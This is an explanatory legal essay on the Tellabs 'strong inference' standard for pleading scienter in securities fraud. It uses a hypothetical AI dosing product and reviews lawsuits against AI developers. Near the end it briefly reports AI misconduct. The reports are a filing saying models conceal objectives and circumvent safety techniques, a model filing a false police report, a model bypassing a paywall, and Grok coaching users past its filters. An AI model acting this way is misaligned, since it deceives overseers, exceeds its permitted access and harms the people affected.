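# The Tellabs "strong inference" standard and proof that an AI developer knew of a safety defect

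## What must a complaint say about a defendant's state of mind?

In the United States, investors who lose money because a company or its executives deceived them can sue for securities fraud under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and its accompanying regulation, Rule 10b-5. They must prove both that a statement was false and that the defendant acted with scienter, which means an intention "to deceive, manipulate, or defraud" or, in the courts of appeals, a severe form of recklessness. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 (PSLRA), their complaint must state facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter, before they have seen the company's files. In *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2007) wrote for the Supreme Court that this inference must be cogent and at least as compelling as any innocent explanation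 of the same facts.

The rule matters to anyone who wants to hold an AI developer to its public statements about safety. A developer's test results, incident reports and internal messages may show that its staff knew of a safety defect (a harmful behaviour or a safeguard that fails). But the developer holds those records, and investors usually have to write their complaint without them.

### The stages of a lawsuit

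A civil case in federal court begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) alleges what happened and which law the defendant broke. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the complaint is legally insufficient. The judge hears no testimony at this stage and decides whether the complaint would be sufficient if the facts it alleges were true.

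If the case survives, discovery begins, and each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The defendant may then seek summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Any remaining claims go to trial, where the plaintiff must show that her account is more likely true than not.

This process can take years. Investors sued Philips in 2021 over a recall of breathing devices. The court ruled on the first motion to dismiss in September 2024 and allowed part of the case to proceed, and fact discovery ran through 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

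### Three pleading rules

A hypothetical case shows what each rule requires investors to write about what an executive knew. Dosewell is an AI system that checks hospital drug orders and warns the nurse when a dose is dangerous. Its developer's chief executive tells investors, "No missed warning has ever harmed a patient." Months later, a newspaper reports that Dosewell had missed a tenfold overdose before she spoke, and that a child had suffered lasting injury. The share price falls and investors sue.

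Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires complaints in general to contain "a short and plain statement of the claim". For fifty years judges quoted a 1957 decision, *Conley v. Gibson*, which let a complaint fail only if the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" entitling him to win. Justice David Souter (2007) abandoned that phrase in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*. Telephone subscribers had accused four regional phone companies of conspiring to keep newcomers out and to stay off one another's territory, but the facts they pleaded showed only that the companies behaved alike. Each company had its own reasons to do so, so the facts were consistent with a conspiracy but didn't suggest one. The Court now required enough facts to make a claim plausible. Souter wrote that this was not a "probability requirement" and that a judge must let a plausible claim proceed even if he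 doubts the plaintiff can prove it. The Harvard Law Review's *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2009) describes how the Court extended the test beyond antitrust law two years later, in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*.

How much a complaint must say about a defendant's state of mind depends on the claim. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly, an antitrust case against phone companies, Justice Souter contrasted the complaint with a model form for pleading negligence, since withdrawn. The form required little more than a statement that the defendant's car struck the plaintiff on a named highway at a given date and time. The plaintiff did not have to allege what the driver was thinking.

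Rule 9(b) sets a different standard for fraud. The plaintiff must state the circumstances of the fraud "with particularity", meaning who said what, when, where, and why it was false. Knowledge and intent "may be alleged generally", because an outsider can look up what an executive said but can rarely find out what she was thinking.

*Iqbal* narrowed that second sentence. The plaintiff had sued Attorney General John Ashcroft and FBI director Robert Mueller over his detention in harsh conditions, alleging that they acted "solely on account of" his religion, race or national origin. The Court treated this as a bare conclusion. It read "generally" to mean that a plaintiff can plead state of mind without particularity but must still give facts that make it plausible. Benjamin Spencer (2020), in *Proposed Amendment to Rule 9(b)*, argues that the Court misread the rule. He says its drafters borrowed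 it from an English rule that required no supporting facts about a person's mind, and he asked the federal rules committee to restore that meaning in plain words. His history may well be right, but the appeals courts have followed *Iqbal*, and he lists rulings from five of them. Under Rule 9(b), the Dosewell investors would give the date and words of the statement and add enough facts to make the executive's knowledge plausible. They might allege that the hospital wrote to the company about the child and that such letters normally went to senior staff.

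The PSLRA extends the particularity requirement from the circumstances of the fraud, which Rule 9(b) already covers, to the facts about the defendant's state of mind. For each act or omission that allegedly broke the law, the plaintiff must "state with particularity facts giving rise to a strong inference that the defendant ..." (15 U.S.C. § 78u-4(b)(2)). Investors who challenge five statements must therefore support the inference for each one. In the Dosewell case, they would want to plead, for example, that a former safety manager handed the chief executive the hospital's letter on 3 March and that the chief executive spoke to investors on 10 May.

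Subsection (b)(1) also requires the investors to "specify each statement alleged to have been misleading" and explain why it was misleading. Lawyers often plead "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes something without knowing it first-hand. The subscribers in *Twombly* alleged a conspiracy that way. An investor who pleads this way about a misleading statement or omission must state with particularity all the facts on which she formed the belief, and a hunch that somebody must have told the chief executive is not enough.

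In a suit by investors in the company Vivus, the Ninth Circuit (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states, said that a securities fraud complaint must meet all the requirements of Rule 8, Rule 9 and the PSLRA. If it falls short of the PSLRA's requirements and a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge must dismiss it.

### The discovery stay and the reasons for it

In an ordinary case, a plaintiff whose complaint survives on thin facts can look for better ones in the defendant's files. In a securities case, subsection (b)(3) halts "all discovery and other proceedings" while "any motion to dismiss" is pending, unless the court finds that a party needs particular material to preserve evidence or avoid undue prejudice. The company must keep the relevant documents in the meantime, but it does not have to hand them over.

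Courts have read the stay broadly. In *Medhekar v. United States Dist. Court for the N. Dist. of California*, the Ninth Circuit applied it even to the initial disclosures that federal rules make parties exchange, reasoning that a securities complaint must be judged on what the plaintiffs actually know, without help from what defendants produce after they are sued. In the Philips case, the investors amended their complaint after fact discovery had ended, adding, among other things, a new theory of scienter. The defendants moved to dismiss, most of them only in part, and in July 2026 a federal judge in New York held that the stay applied again and covered even expert discovery. Sullivan & Cromwell, which urges defendants to use the ruling, believes it is the first to apply the stay to expert work after fact discovery has closed. Investors can still gather some evidence without discovery, such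 as by interviewing former employees.

Congress created this obstacle deliberately, and the House and Senate negotiators explained why in a joint statement printed in the Congressional Record's *Privileges of the House* (1995). They had heard that lawyers sued almost automatically when a share price moved, with only a "faint hope" that discovery would turn up a case. They had also heard that these lawyers chose defendants for their wealth or insurance, ran up discovery costs until settling was cheaper than fighting, and manipulated the clients they claimed to represent. In the Senate debate on 5 December, a supporter of the bill cited an estimate that discovery makes up 80 percent of the cost of defending a securities suit (Congressional Record, 1995). Souter later quoted a similar figure, as much as 90 percent, for litigation in which the parties use discovery actively. The negotiators also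 called private suits an "indispensable tool" for defrauded investors, so their stated aim was not to abolish such suits.

President Clinton thought the bill would shut out good claims along with bad ones. In his *Veto of H.R. 1058* (1995), he said he would accept the pleading standard of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, which was then the strictest in the country. But the negotiators had made clear they wanted a stricter one, and he feared judges would dismiss the claims of even badly wronged investors "before they have a chance to prove their case". Both houses overrode him within three days, according to the official congressional history, *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995* (1995).

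### Knowing of a defect and knowing that a statement is false

The "required state of mind" in (b)(2) depends on the claim. American law grades states of mind from none at all up to a deliberate lie, and a person must be careless about something or know something. With Dosewell, that could be the defect or the chief executive's statement assuring people that no patient had come to harm. Suppose the defect is that the software misses one dangerous order in forty, and the developer's own tests had shown this before she spoke.

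| State of mind | Toward the defect | Toward the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability (state of mind irrelevant) | Dosewell was unreasonably dangerous, whatever anyone knew | The statement was false, whatever she knew |
| Negligence ("should have known") | A careful developer would have found the misses | A careful executive would have found out about the child |
| Recklessness | The developer ignored an obvious danger to patients | She ignored an obvious danger of misleading investors |
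| Actual knowledge | She had read the test results | She had read the hospital's letter |
| Intent to deceive or harm | Someone meant patients to come to harm | She meant investors to believe something false |

The child's family, suing over the injury, would rely on the middle column and might need to show no more than its first two rows describe. Scienter covers only the last three rows of the right-hand column. Of these, recklessness is the least settled. Ginsburg noted that every court of appeals to consider recklessness had accepted it, though they disagreed about how extreme it must be. The Supreme Court had not decided whether it is enough. Negligence about the truth of a statement is not fraud under section 10(b).

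The statute's wording explains why the right-hand column governs. The strong inference must relate to the "act or omission alleged to violate" the securities laws, and selling a dangerous product does not in itself violate section 10(b), but misleading investors about it does. Another part of the 1995 Act is more explicit that the relevant knowledge is about the representation. Under that part, a person knowingly breaks the law by making an untrue statement "with actual knowledge that the representation is false", and recklessness does not count. That definition helps decide whether a defendant owes all the damages or only a share, and it does not set a pleading rule.

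Suppose the chief executive had read the test results and knew the one-in-forty figure when she spoke, so she knew of the defect. But a clerk had filed the hospital's letter without passing it on, and she believed that nurses had caught every error the software missed, so she did not know that her statement was false. The test results would help the family a great deal, but on their own they would not give the investors evidence that she knew her statement was false. If the letter had reached her desk a week before she spoke, the investors would have that evidence, even if she had never heard of the tests.

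In practice the two kinds of knowledge overlap. Someone who knows that the software misses one dangerous order in forty, in hospitals that handle thousands of orders a day, has reason to suspect that a patient has been harmed. If she assured investors, without asking anyone to check, that no patient had been harmed, they would call that reckless. The company would answer that she relied on the lack of reports from the hospitals, which was careless at worst, and the judge would have to compare the two accounts.

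The investors could also argue that the statement misled by omission. Subsection (b)(1) covers statements that mislead because the speaker left out a necessary fact. On that theory, the chief executive was at fault for offering the reassurance without the one-in-forty figure. Her knowledge of the defect would count for much more, because she withheld the fact she knew. The investors would still need particular facts suggesting that she realised, or recklessly ignored, how the reassurance would sound without that figure. If the company had said nothing that bore on Dosewell's safety, the investors would have no statement to challenge, however much its engineers knew.

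## How does a court decide whether an inference is "strong"?

In *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007), the Supreme Court considered a claim by people who had bought Tellabs shares between 11 December 2000 and 19 June 2001, as a boom in fibre-optic equipment was ending. They alleged that the chief executive, Richard Notebaert, had assured them that two of the company's switching systems for telephone companies were selling well when he knew they were not. The TITAN 5500 was almost ten years old and accounted for more than half of Tellabs's sales, and the company was promoting the TITAN 6500 as its successor.

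Judge Diane Wood (2006) reviewed the statements in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs, Inc.* for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. On the first day of the period, Tellabs announced, "The TITAN 6500 system is available now." In the annual report that February, Notebaert and the chairman, Richard Birck, denied that the 5500 had peaked and called it "still going strong". When an analyst asked in March whether demand for the 5500 was weakening at all, Notebaert replied that it was continuing to "maintain its growth rate". On 19 June the company cut its sales forecast for the quarter from at least $780 million to $500 million. The shares, which had traded as high as $67, fell to $15.87 the next day.

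The investors used 27 confidential sources to reconstruct what had happened inside the company. Verizon, the largest customer, had roughly halved its orders for the 5500 in January. Tellabs had paid a research firm $100,000 for a forecast, which showed the market for the 5500 disappearing, and its own marketing staff then predicted a $400 million fall in revenue. Tellabs did not ship any 6500s during the period. It had also sent customers 5500s they had not ordered, a practice known as channel stuffing, and customers returned so many that it had to lease extra storage. According to a Tellabs sales director, Notebaert saw weekly sales reports.

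The trial judge dismissed the complaint twice. The second time, she accepted that the investors had adequately pleaded that some statements were misleading, but not that anyone had acted with scienter. Wood and her colleagues disagreed with the trial judge about Notebaert. Wood wrote that it was enough if "a reasonable person could infer" the required intent from the facts alleged. They agreed with the trial judge about Birck, though they found it a close question. He had last spoken about the 5500 in February, a month before its decline became obvious, and the 80,000 shares he sold that month were only one percent of his holdings.

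### The disagreement among the appeals courts

Congress had not defined "strong inference", so Wood had several tests to choose from. Appeals courts disagreed about what kind of facts could create one and about whether a judge should weigh innocent explanations against guilty ones.

The Second and Third Circuits let investors plead either a defendant's motive and opportunity to commit fraud or strong circumstantial evidence of recklessness or conscious misbehaviour. Six other circuits treated motive and opportunity as useful but not decisive, and looked at all the facts together. The Ninth Circuit was among the strictest, although lawyers had generally regarded it as the most lax before 1995, according to the securities-law site SEC Actions.

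The Ninth Circuit set out its position in 1999 in *Janas v. McCracken*, which lawyers usually call *Silicon Graphics* after the computer maker involved. An investor alleged that the company's officers had told the market that a new workstation was shipping in volume, although internal reports had warned them that defective chips were holding up production. Six officers sold $13.8 million of shares within fifteen weeks. Judge Joseph Sneed required facts pointing to "deliberate recklessness", which he described as recklessness that strongly suggests actual intent. The investor had not identified who wrote the reports or which officers received them, and had given too little of their contents. The officers had together kept 90 percent of the shares and options they could have sold. Sneed concluded that the complaint supported some inference of fraud, but not a strong one.

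Sneed reasoned that Congress had borrowed the words "strong inference" from the Second Circuit while refusing to adopt that court's case law, so it must have wanted a stricter standard. A judge who dissented from the Ninth Circuit's refusal to rehear the case objected that every other circuit to interpret the statute had left the required state of mind unchanged. Wood later took the same view, and the statute's text supports her, because it refers to "the required state of mind" without redefining it. If Congress had wanted to change what investors must prove as well as what they must plead, it could have said so.

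The circuits also disagreed about how to treat innocent explanations. The Sixth Circuit allowed investors only "the most plausible of competing inferences", and Ascher and Stotland (2007) counted four circuits with that requirement. Wood declined to follow them. She thought that choosing between two believable accounts of a person's intent looked like the jury's job, which the Seventh Amendment protects. The Supreme Court took the case to settle this disagreement.

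### The four steps

On 21 June 2007 the Court set aside the Seventh Circuit's ruling by eight votes to one. Six of the eight endorsed Ginsburg's test, while Justices Antonin Scalia and Samuel Alito wanted a stricter one. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the complaint against Tellabs met the test.

Under Ginsburg's test, a judge first accepts the factual allegations as true, as on any motion to dismiss. If the investors allege that Notebaert saw weekly sales reports, the judge assumes that he did. A jury will decide whether the sales director is believable, if the case gets that far. The judge decides only what the reports suggest about Notebaert's state of mind.

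The judge then considers all the allegations together, rather than asking whether any one of them would be enough alone. The judge also considers documents the complaint relies on, which can hurt the investors' case. In *Silicon Graphics*, the judges used the officers' regulatory filings, which the investor herself had cited, to assess how much of their stock the officers had sold.

In the third step, which Wood had refused to take, the judge compares the explanation that the defendant knew or was reckless with the innocent explanations that the same facts would support. The Supreme Court called this inquiry "inherently comparative". The guilty explanation has to be "cogent and compelling", and it is not enough that a reasonable person could believe it. But it does not have to be irrefutable, or even the most plausible one.

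If the two explanations are equally compelling, the investors defeat the motion to dismiss. Ginsburg noted that her test never forces them to plead more than they would have to prove at trial. She also thought Wood's concern about juries was misplaced. Congress created the claim, so it may decide what a plaintiff must plead to bring it, and the jury's role begins once the plaintiff has done so.

Suppose the investors in the Dosewell case allege that the hospital's letter about the injured child reached the chief executive's office a week before she spoke. She may have read it, or an assistant may have filed it unread. A judge who found both accounts cogent and equally likely would let the case proceed. If the complaint also showed that the office received hundreds of letters a week and that she rarely opened any, the innocent account would be more likely and the judge would dismiss the case.

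### Missing motives and vague allegations

Tellabs argued that the case failed because Notebaert had no financial motive, noting that the investors had not alleged that he sold any shares during the period. Ginsburg agreed that personal gain can weigh heavily in favour of scienter, but held that a complaint can survive without alleging it. How much it matters depends on the rest of the complaint.

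The company also attacked the channel-stuffing allegations as too vague. A manufacturer may push extra stock on customers legitimately, for instance by offering discounts, or illegitimately, by writing up orders that nobody placed. Tellabs said the investors had not specified which kind Notebaert knew about. Ginsburg answered that "omissions and ambiguities count against inferring scienter", but that a judge should still consider a vague allegation along with the rest. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, did not think these allegations were vague. The investors had alleged that Notebaert worked directly with sales staff on the practice, that employees wrote purchase orders for products customers did not want, and that Tellabs backdated sales from 2001 into 2000.

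Alito would have excluded vague allegations entirely, because the statute requires the strong inference to arise from facts stated with particularity. He argued that judges already give vague allegations less weight in ordinary cases, so the particularity requirement has no effect if they do only that in securities cases. Alito seems to have the better argument on the wording of the statute, and Ginsburg did not answer it directly.

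Her approach nevertheless became the law, and it helped investors in the Ninth Circuit. In *South Ferry LP v. Killinger* (2008), shareholders of the mortgage lender Washington Mutual alleged that its officers had praised computer systems for managing interest-rate risk when the systems did not work properly together. Judge Ronald Gould wrote that *Silicon Graphics* and the rulings that followed it had perhaps been too demanding in dismissing vague allegations outright. After *Tellabs*, a "series of less precise allegations" could together be enough. But he added that if investors rely only on the defendants' senior positions, the inference that the defendants knew will usually be little stronger than the inference that they did not.

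Press reports treated *Tellabs* as a defeat for investors. Roger Parloff (2007), in *Supreme Court deals blow to securities class actions, 8-1*, wrote on the day of the ruling that investors would now need fairly convincing evidence of fraud before they could even start a lawsuit. Kevin LaCroix, of the blog *The D&O Diary*, thought the ruling was more of a draw and that its practical effect would vary from circuit to circuit. The Washington Mutual case supports his view. SEC Actions' *Inferences From Core Operations Under Tellabs* (2008) concluded that the ruling had clearly lowered the standard in the Ninth Circuit. The Supreme Court had raised the standard in the Seventh Circuit by rejecting Wood's looser test.

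### The jade falcon and probable cause

Scalia would have required scienter to be more plausible than innocence, so a tie would not have been enough. If a jade falcon were stolen from a room that only A and B could enter, he thought, there would be no strong inference that B was the thief.

Ginsburg replied in a footnote that the police and the falcon's owner would find the inference against B quite strong, "certainly strong enough to warrant further investigation". She added that a plaintiff can sometimes win when two explanations are equally likely, as in *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case in which a man wounded by a gunshot recovered from two defendants although he could prove only that they were equally likely to have shot him. Scalia answered that the owner of a stolen falcon is no impartial judge, and that *Summers* is famous because it departs from the ordinary rule that the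 defendant wins when the evidence is evenly balanced. He found it inconceivable that Congress had wanted to favor plaintiffs in close cases through a law meant to make pleading harder.

Scalia is probably right about ordinary English, since few people would call an even chance a strong inference. But Ginsburg's point about investigation better suits a motion to dismiss, because an investor who survives one has won only the chance to look for evidence. Scalia doubted that the choice between the two tests would change many results, because competing explanations are rarely exactly balanced.

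Alito agreed with Scalia that the alleged facts should have to make scienter more likely than not. This would match the test judges use at summary judgment, and he thought Congress had probably adopted a familiar test rather than invented a new one. Ginsburg replied that the parties have normally had discovery by summary judgment. She thought it unlikely that Congress, without saying so, had meant judges to apply the same test to a complaint before discovery.

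Stevens proposed a test that was easier on investors. He would have asked whether the facts gave probable cause to believe that the defendant had acted with scienter, borrowing the standard police must meet to arrest a suspect. He argued that the pleading rule protects companies from expensive and intrusive discovery, much as probable cause protects citizens from intrusive searches, and that judges already know how to apply probable cause. He also thought it most unlikely that Congress had meant to make a civil case harder to start than a criminal one.

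Under Stevens's test, a judge would not always have to consider innocent explanations. He gave the example of a known drug dealer who leaves a building with a suspicious package immediately after a confirmed drug deal. A judge could draw a strong inference that the dealer took part without debating whether he had another reason to leave at that moment. Ginsburg did not discuss probable cause, but she had written that nobody can decide the strength of an inference "in a vacuum". Stevens's example arguably supports her view, because the inference is strong when the dealer is so unlikely to have an innocent reason for being there at that time with that package. Stevens would have let the Tellabs complaint proceed.

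### The same complaint under the new test

On 17 January 2008 the Seventh Circuit applied Ginsburg's test and again let the investors' case go forward. Judge Richard Posner (2008), in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Incorporated*, divided the test into two parts. The inference of scienter must be cogent, and it must be as cogent as the inference that there was no scienter. He found it easier to start with the second part, the comparison.

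Either the people responsible for the statements knew they were false or were reckless about it, or they had made innocent or careless mistakes, perhaps because lower-level staff had given them wrong figures. Posner thought the second explanation "exceedingly unlikely". The 5500 and the 6500 were as important to Tellabs as Windows XP and Vista were to Microsoft, and he found it very hard to believe that no senior manager involved in the statements knew how badly the products were selling.

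Posner then tested the innocent explanations against the details. He found it highly implausible that "available" was company jargon meaning only that Tellabs was ready to take orders for the 6500, given Notebaert's other remarks, such as his claim in April that Tellabs was building and shipping everything it could. Channel stuffing might have been a way to make distributors work harder, but the huge number of returns suggested that Tellabs was hiding weak demand, and Posner thought such a plan would have needed approval at the highest level.

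The defendants argued that they had nothing to gain, since they had admitted the truth within months and nobody had made money from the delay. Posner wrote that this confused the benefits they expected with those they received. Notebaert might have hoped that sales would recover before anyone noticed. Posner compared this to an embezzler who hopes to win at the racetrack and replace the money before his employer misses it, and who has taken that gamble even if he loses.

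To explain "cogent", Posner imagined a man who wakes with a sharp pain in his abdomen. The man suspects his recent gall bladder operation, but the pain could just as well have many other causes, so the inference is not cogent. If a doctor then rules out everything except the operation and an ulcer, and is 99 percent certain it was the operation, the inference becomes cogent because the only other explanation is very unlikely. Posner found the inference of the company's scienter cogent too. He considered the chief executive, Notebaert, separately, and thought it "conceivable" but again exceedingly unlikely that he was merely repeating lies other executives had told him.

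Georgiou and Daley (2008), lawyers at a firm that represents investors, welcomed the ruling because Posner had treated the importance of the two products as evidence of what senior managers knew. Defence lawyers had often argued that a product's importance could not contribute to a strong inference. The result also suggests that Scalia and Alito were right to expect small differences between tests to matter little in practice, since the investors won with the same complaint under both Wood's looser test in 2006 and the later, stricter one.

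### An interpretation in terms of odds

Ginsburg asked how likely one conclusion is compared with others, and required scienter to be "at least as likely" as any plausible alternative. It is natural to turn this into a calculation. Posner wrote of probabilities in his abdominal-pain example, but no court in the Tellabs litigation applied a formula, and what follows is an interpretation of the test and not part of the law. It relies on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

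posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the defendant knew, before the judge considers a particular piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely that evidence would be if she knew than if she did not. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which take the evidence into account. On this reading, investors meet the comparative part of the test if the posterior odds are at least 1 to 1.

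Suppose fifty chief executives are in the same position as Dosewell's, and ten of them know about the injured child, so the prior odds of knowledge are 1 to 4. The investors allege that, two days before she spoke, the chief executive asked whether the company's insurance covered injuries to patients. If 60 percent of the executives who knew would ask this, and 10 percent of those who did not, the question is six times as likely from an executive who knew. Six of the ten who knew would have asked, and four of the forty who did not, so the odds that an executive who asked also knew are 6 to 4, or 1.5 to 1. These odds are better than even, so the complaint passes.

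Suppose the prior odds that she knew are 1 to 4, and that only 30 percent of people who knew would have asked about insurance, compared with 10 percent of those who did not know. Of 50 people in her position, 10 would have known, and three of them would have asked. Four of the 40 who did not know would also have asked. Her question therefore raises the probability that she knew from 20 percent to about 43 percent, but the odds are still only 0.75 to 1, so the complaint fails. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the investors need evidence that is at least four times as likely if she knew as if she did not.

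The figures are invented, and a judge would have no reliable way to find real ones. The prior odds are the worst problem, because Ginsburg did not tell judges what odds to start from. Two judges could therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still reach opposite results. A judge who started at 1 to 20, because he thought executives seldom lie about injured children, would end at 0.3 to 1 and dismiss even the stronger complaint.

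The formula also leaves out cogency, which Posner treated as a separate condition. If a pain has ten equally likely causes, one of which is an operation, the operation is as likely as any other cause, but the chance that it caused the pain is only one in ten. The cogency requirement stops a complaint from surviving on a tie like that. Its effect on a tie between just two explanations is less clear. Posner wrote that an inference much more likely than its only alternative is necessarily cogent, but he did not have to decide about an even split.

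The comparison is harder when there are several innocent explanations. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Dosewell's chief executive read the hospital's letter, a 35 percent chance that an assistant filed it, and a 25 percent chance that it never arrived. Knowledge is more likely than either innocent explanation alone, but less likely than the two combined (40 percent against 60 percent). Ginsburg's phrase "any opposing inference" suggests that the judge should compare knowledge with each innocent explanation separately, in which case the investors would win the comparison. Posner compared scienter with "the inference of lack of scienter", which suggests adding the innocent explanations together, and the investors would then lose. The odds calculation above follows Posner because it groups together everyone who did not know.

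Finally, a judge can multiply one likelihood ratio by another only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and they rarely are. Suppose two former employees each recall hearing that the chief executive had taken a call from the hospital, and each account is three times as likely if she knew about the child as if she didn't. If they learned of the call separately, the combined ratio might be nine, and prior odds of 1 to 4 would become 2.25 to 1. If one of them heard it from the other, the ratio is still three, the odds rise only to 0.75 to 1, and the complaint fails. Posner gave weight to the Tellabs sources partly because several of them corroborated one another, but he also noted that their jobs put them in a position to know the facts firsthand.

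## Which lawsuits against AI developers does the standard govern today?

The strong-inference rule applies to a "private action" under the Securities Exchange Act in which the plaintiff can win damages only by proving that the defendant acted with a particular state of mind. It does not cover most of the lawsuits AI developers now face. In November 2026, Oregon, Virginia and four nonprofit groups sued developers over dangers they say the companies knew about, and none of these plaintiffs has to satisfy *Tellabs*.

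The table sorts the main claims by what the plaintiff must prove about the defendant's state of mind. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models.

| Claim | State of mind to prove | Strong inference needed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' fraud suit under section 10(b) | Intent or severe recklessness | Yes | Investors v. Apple, over its Siri assistant |
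| The same suit over a listed company's forecast | Actual knowledge | Yes | Investors v. Vicor, over an expected contract |
| Securities Act suit over an offering document | None, for the company | No | No known suit over a frontier developer's safety disclosures |
| State consumer-protection suit | Varies by state and remedy | No | Oregon and Virginia v. SpaceX |
| California unfair-competition suit | Usually none | No | Four nonprofits v. five developers |
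| Nuisance suit | Often carelessness | No | Mississippi residents v. xAI and SpaceX |
| Injury suit (negligence, product liability, failure to warn) | None, or "should have known" | No | Individuals v. SpaceX, over sexual images made by Grok |
| Punitive damages in an injury suit | Often conscious disregard of a danger | No | Depends on the injury suit |

### Investors' fraud claims

Only a person who bought or sold a security can sue for damages under section 10(b). The parents of a child injured because of Dosewell could not sue under it, and neither could the hospital that paid for the software. Buyers of shares in SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, can sue under it. SpaceX listed in June 2026, according to AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). Anthropic listed in November, and Meta and Google's parent company have been publicly traded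 for years.

SpaceX's shareholders may struggle to get into court. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* describes terms in the public offering that steer shareholder disputes to arbitration and to Texas's Business Court, and that prohibit investor class actions. Lawyers told Law360 that someone would certainly challenge these terms. Federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction over Exchange Act claims, so the Texas court could not hear a section 10(b) suit, but an arbitrator might. It is unclear whether the arbitrator would have to apply the strong-inference rule, because the PSLRA requires a "court" to dismiss an inadequate complaint and does not mention arbitrators.

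Section 10(b) also covers private share sales. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, but a fund that bought OpenAI shares privately because of a false safety claim could still sue, and it would have to meet the same pleading standard. The fund would also have to show that it relied on the claim itself. People who buy on an exchange can usually rely instead on a presumption that the market price reflected the false statement.

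### Forecasts and actual knowledge

Investors have more to prove when the statement is about the future. Another part of the 1995 Act, 15 U.S.C. § 78u-5, protects "forward-looking" statements, such as financial projections and management's plans for its products. Investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading, and recklessness is not enough. If the company made the statement, they must prove that an executive officer who made or approved it knew. The facts in the complaint must therefore support a strong inference of actual knowledge.

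Suppose Dosewell's chief executive says, "Next year's version will catch every dangerous dose," after ignoring three emails asking her to review poor test results. She may have been reckless, but the investors will lose unless the facts suggest she knew the forecast was false. If she had said, "Dosewell catches every dangerous dose," recklessness would be enough. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by promising that future safeguards will work than by saying that its current ones do.

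A company can also protect a forecast by labelling it as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Many courts treat this as a separate defence that works even if the speaker knew the forecast was false.

Neither protection covers statements made in connection with an initial public offering, or statements by companies that do not yet have to file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic cannot use them for forecasts in its offering document, but it can use them for forecasts it makes later. OpenAI cannot use them for forecasts it gives private investors before it starts reporting. Investors who sue under section 10(b) over those forecasts could rely on recklessness. Judges may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, under a doctrine older than the 1995 Act.

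### Claims over an offering document

A company that sells shares to the public must first file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October under the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 of that Act lets buyers sue if the final version misstated an important fact or left out a fact buyers needed. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

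Section 11 does not require buyers to prove scienter, so the strong-inference rule does not apply, although the discovery stay still applies in federal court. If buyers describe the misstatement as fraud, many judges also require them to satisfy Rule 9(b). State of mind can still matter when the statement is an opinion. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is untrue if nobody at the company believed it, but not merely because the safeguards fail.

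A false safety claim in the offering document would therefore be easier to sue over than the same words in an interview a month later. Buyers of Anthropic's shares might struggle to find a false claim, though, because the company warned them at such length. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

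Some of the warnings describe problems that already exist. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said that its ability to measure alignment, meaning how far the models behave as intended, "may decline as a result". It also warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine its safety research, which its models increasingly carry out, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

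A buyer who had read all this could hardly claim that Anthropic had promised full control of its models. But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Several investors have made that argument about AI, according to Shah, Riper and Nasta in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*. Shareholders of The Trade Desk, an advertising company, alleged that it kept describing AI risks in generic terms after customers had already had trouble with its new AI platform.

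Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* mentions two incidents that an Anthropic shareholder might use to make the same argument. An Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a model bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The argument looks weak because news outlets had reported both incidents by 25 October, the day before Anthropic's filing became public. A similar incident that the company had kept secret would be a much better basis for a claim.

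### Suits by states and nonprofits

The PSLRA's pleading rule covers only private suits, so the SEC does not have to plead a strong inference of scienter. It must still prove scienter when it sues under section 10(b), but for some Securities Act violations it needs to prove only negligence. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes an SEC unit that is examining whether companies represent their AI accurately. According to Shah and colleagues, by 2025 the SEC had brought only a couple of high-profile cases over false claims about AI.

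State attorneys general have sued AI developers directly, and California's has sued OpenAI. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Oregon and Virginia became the first states to sue over Grok, xAI's chatbot. They allege that SpaceX promoted a "spicy mode" that turned photographs of real people into sexual images and videos, and misled consumers about the safeguards. Virginia's investigators found that Grok would tell users which words to avoid to get past its filters. "Weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, wrote in the complaint, as quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

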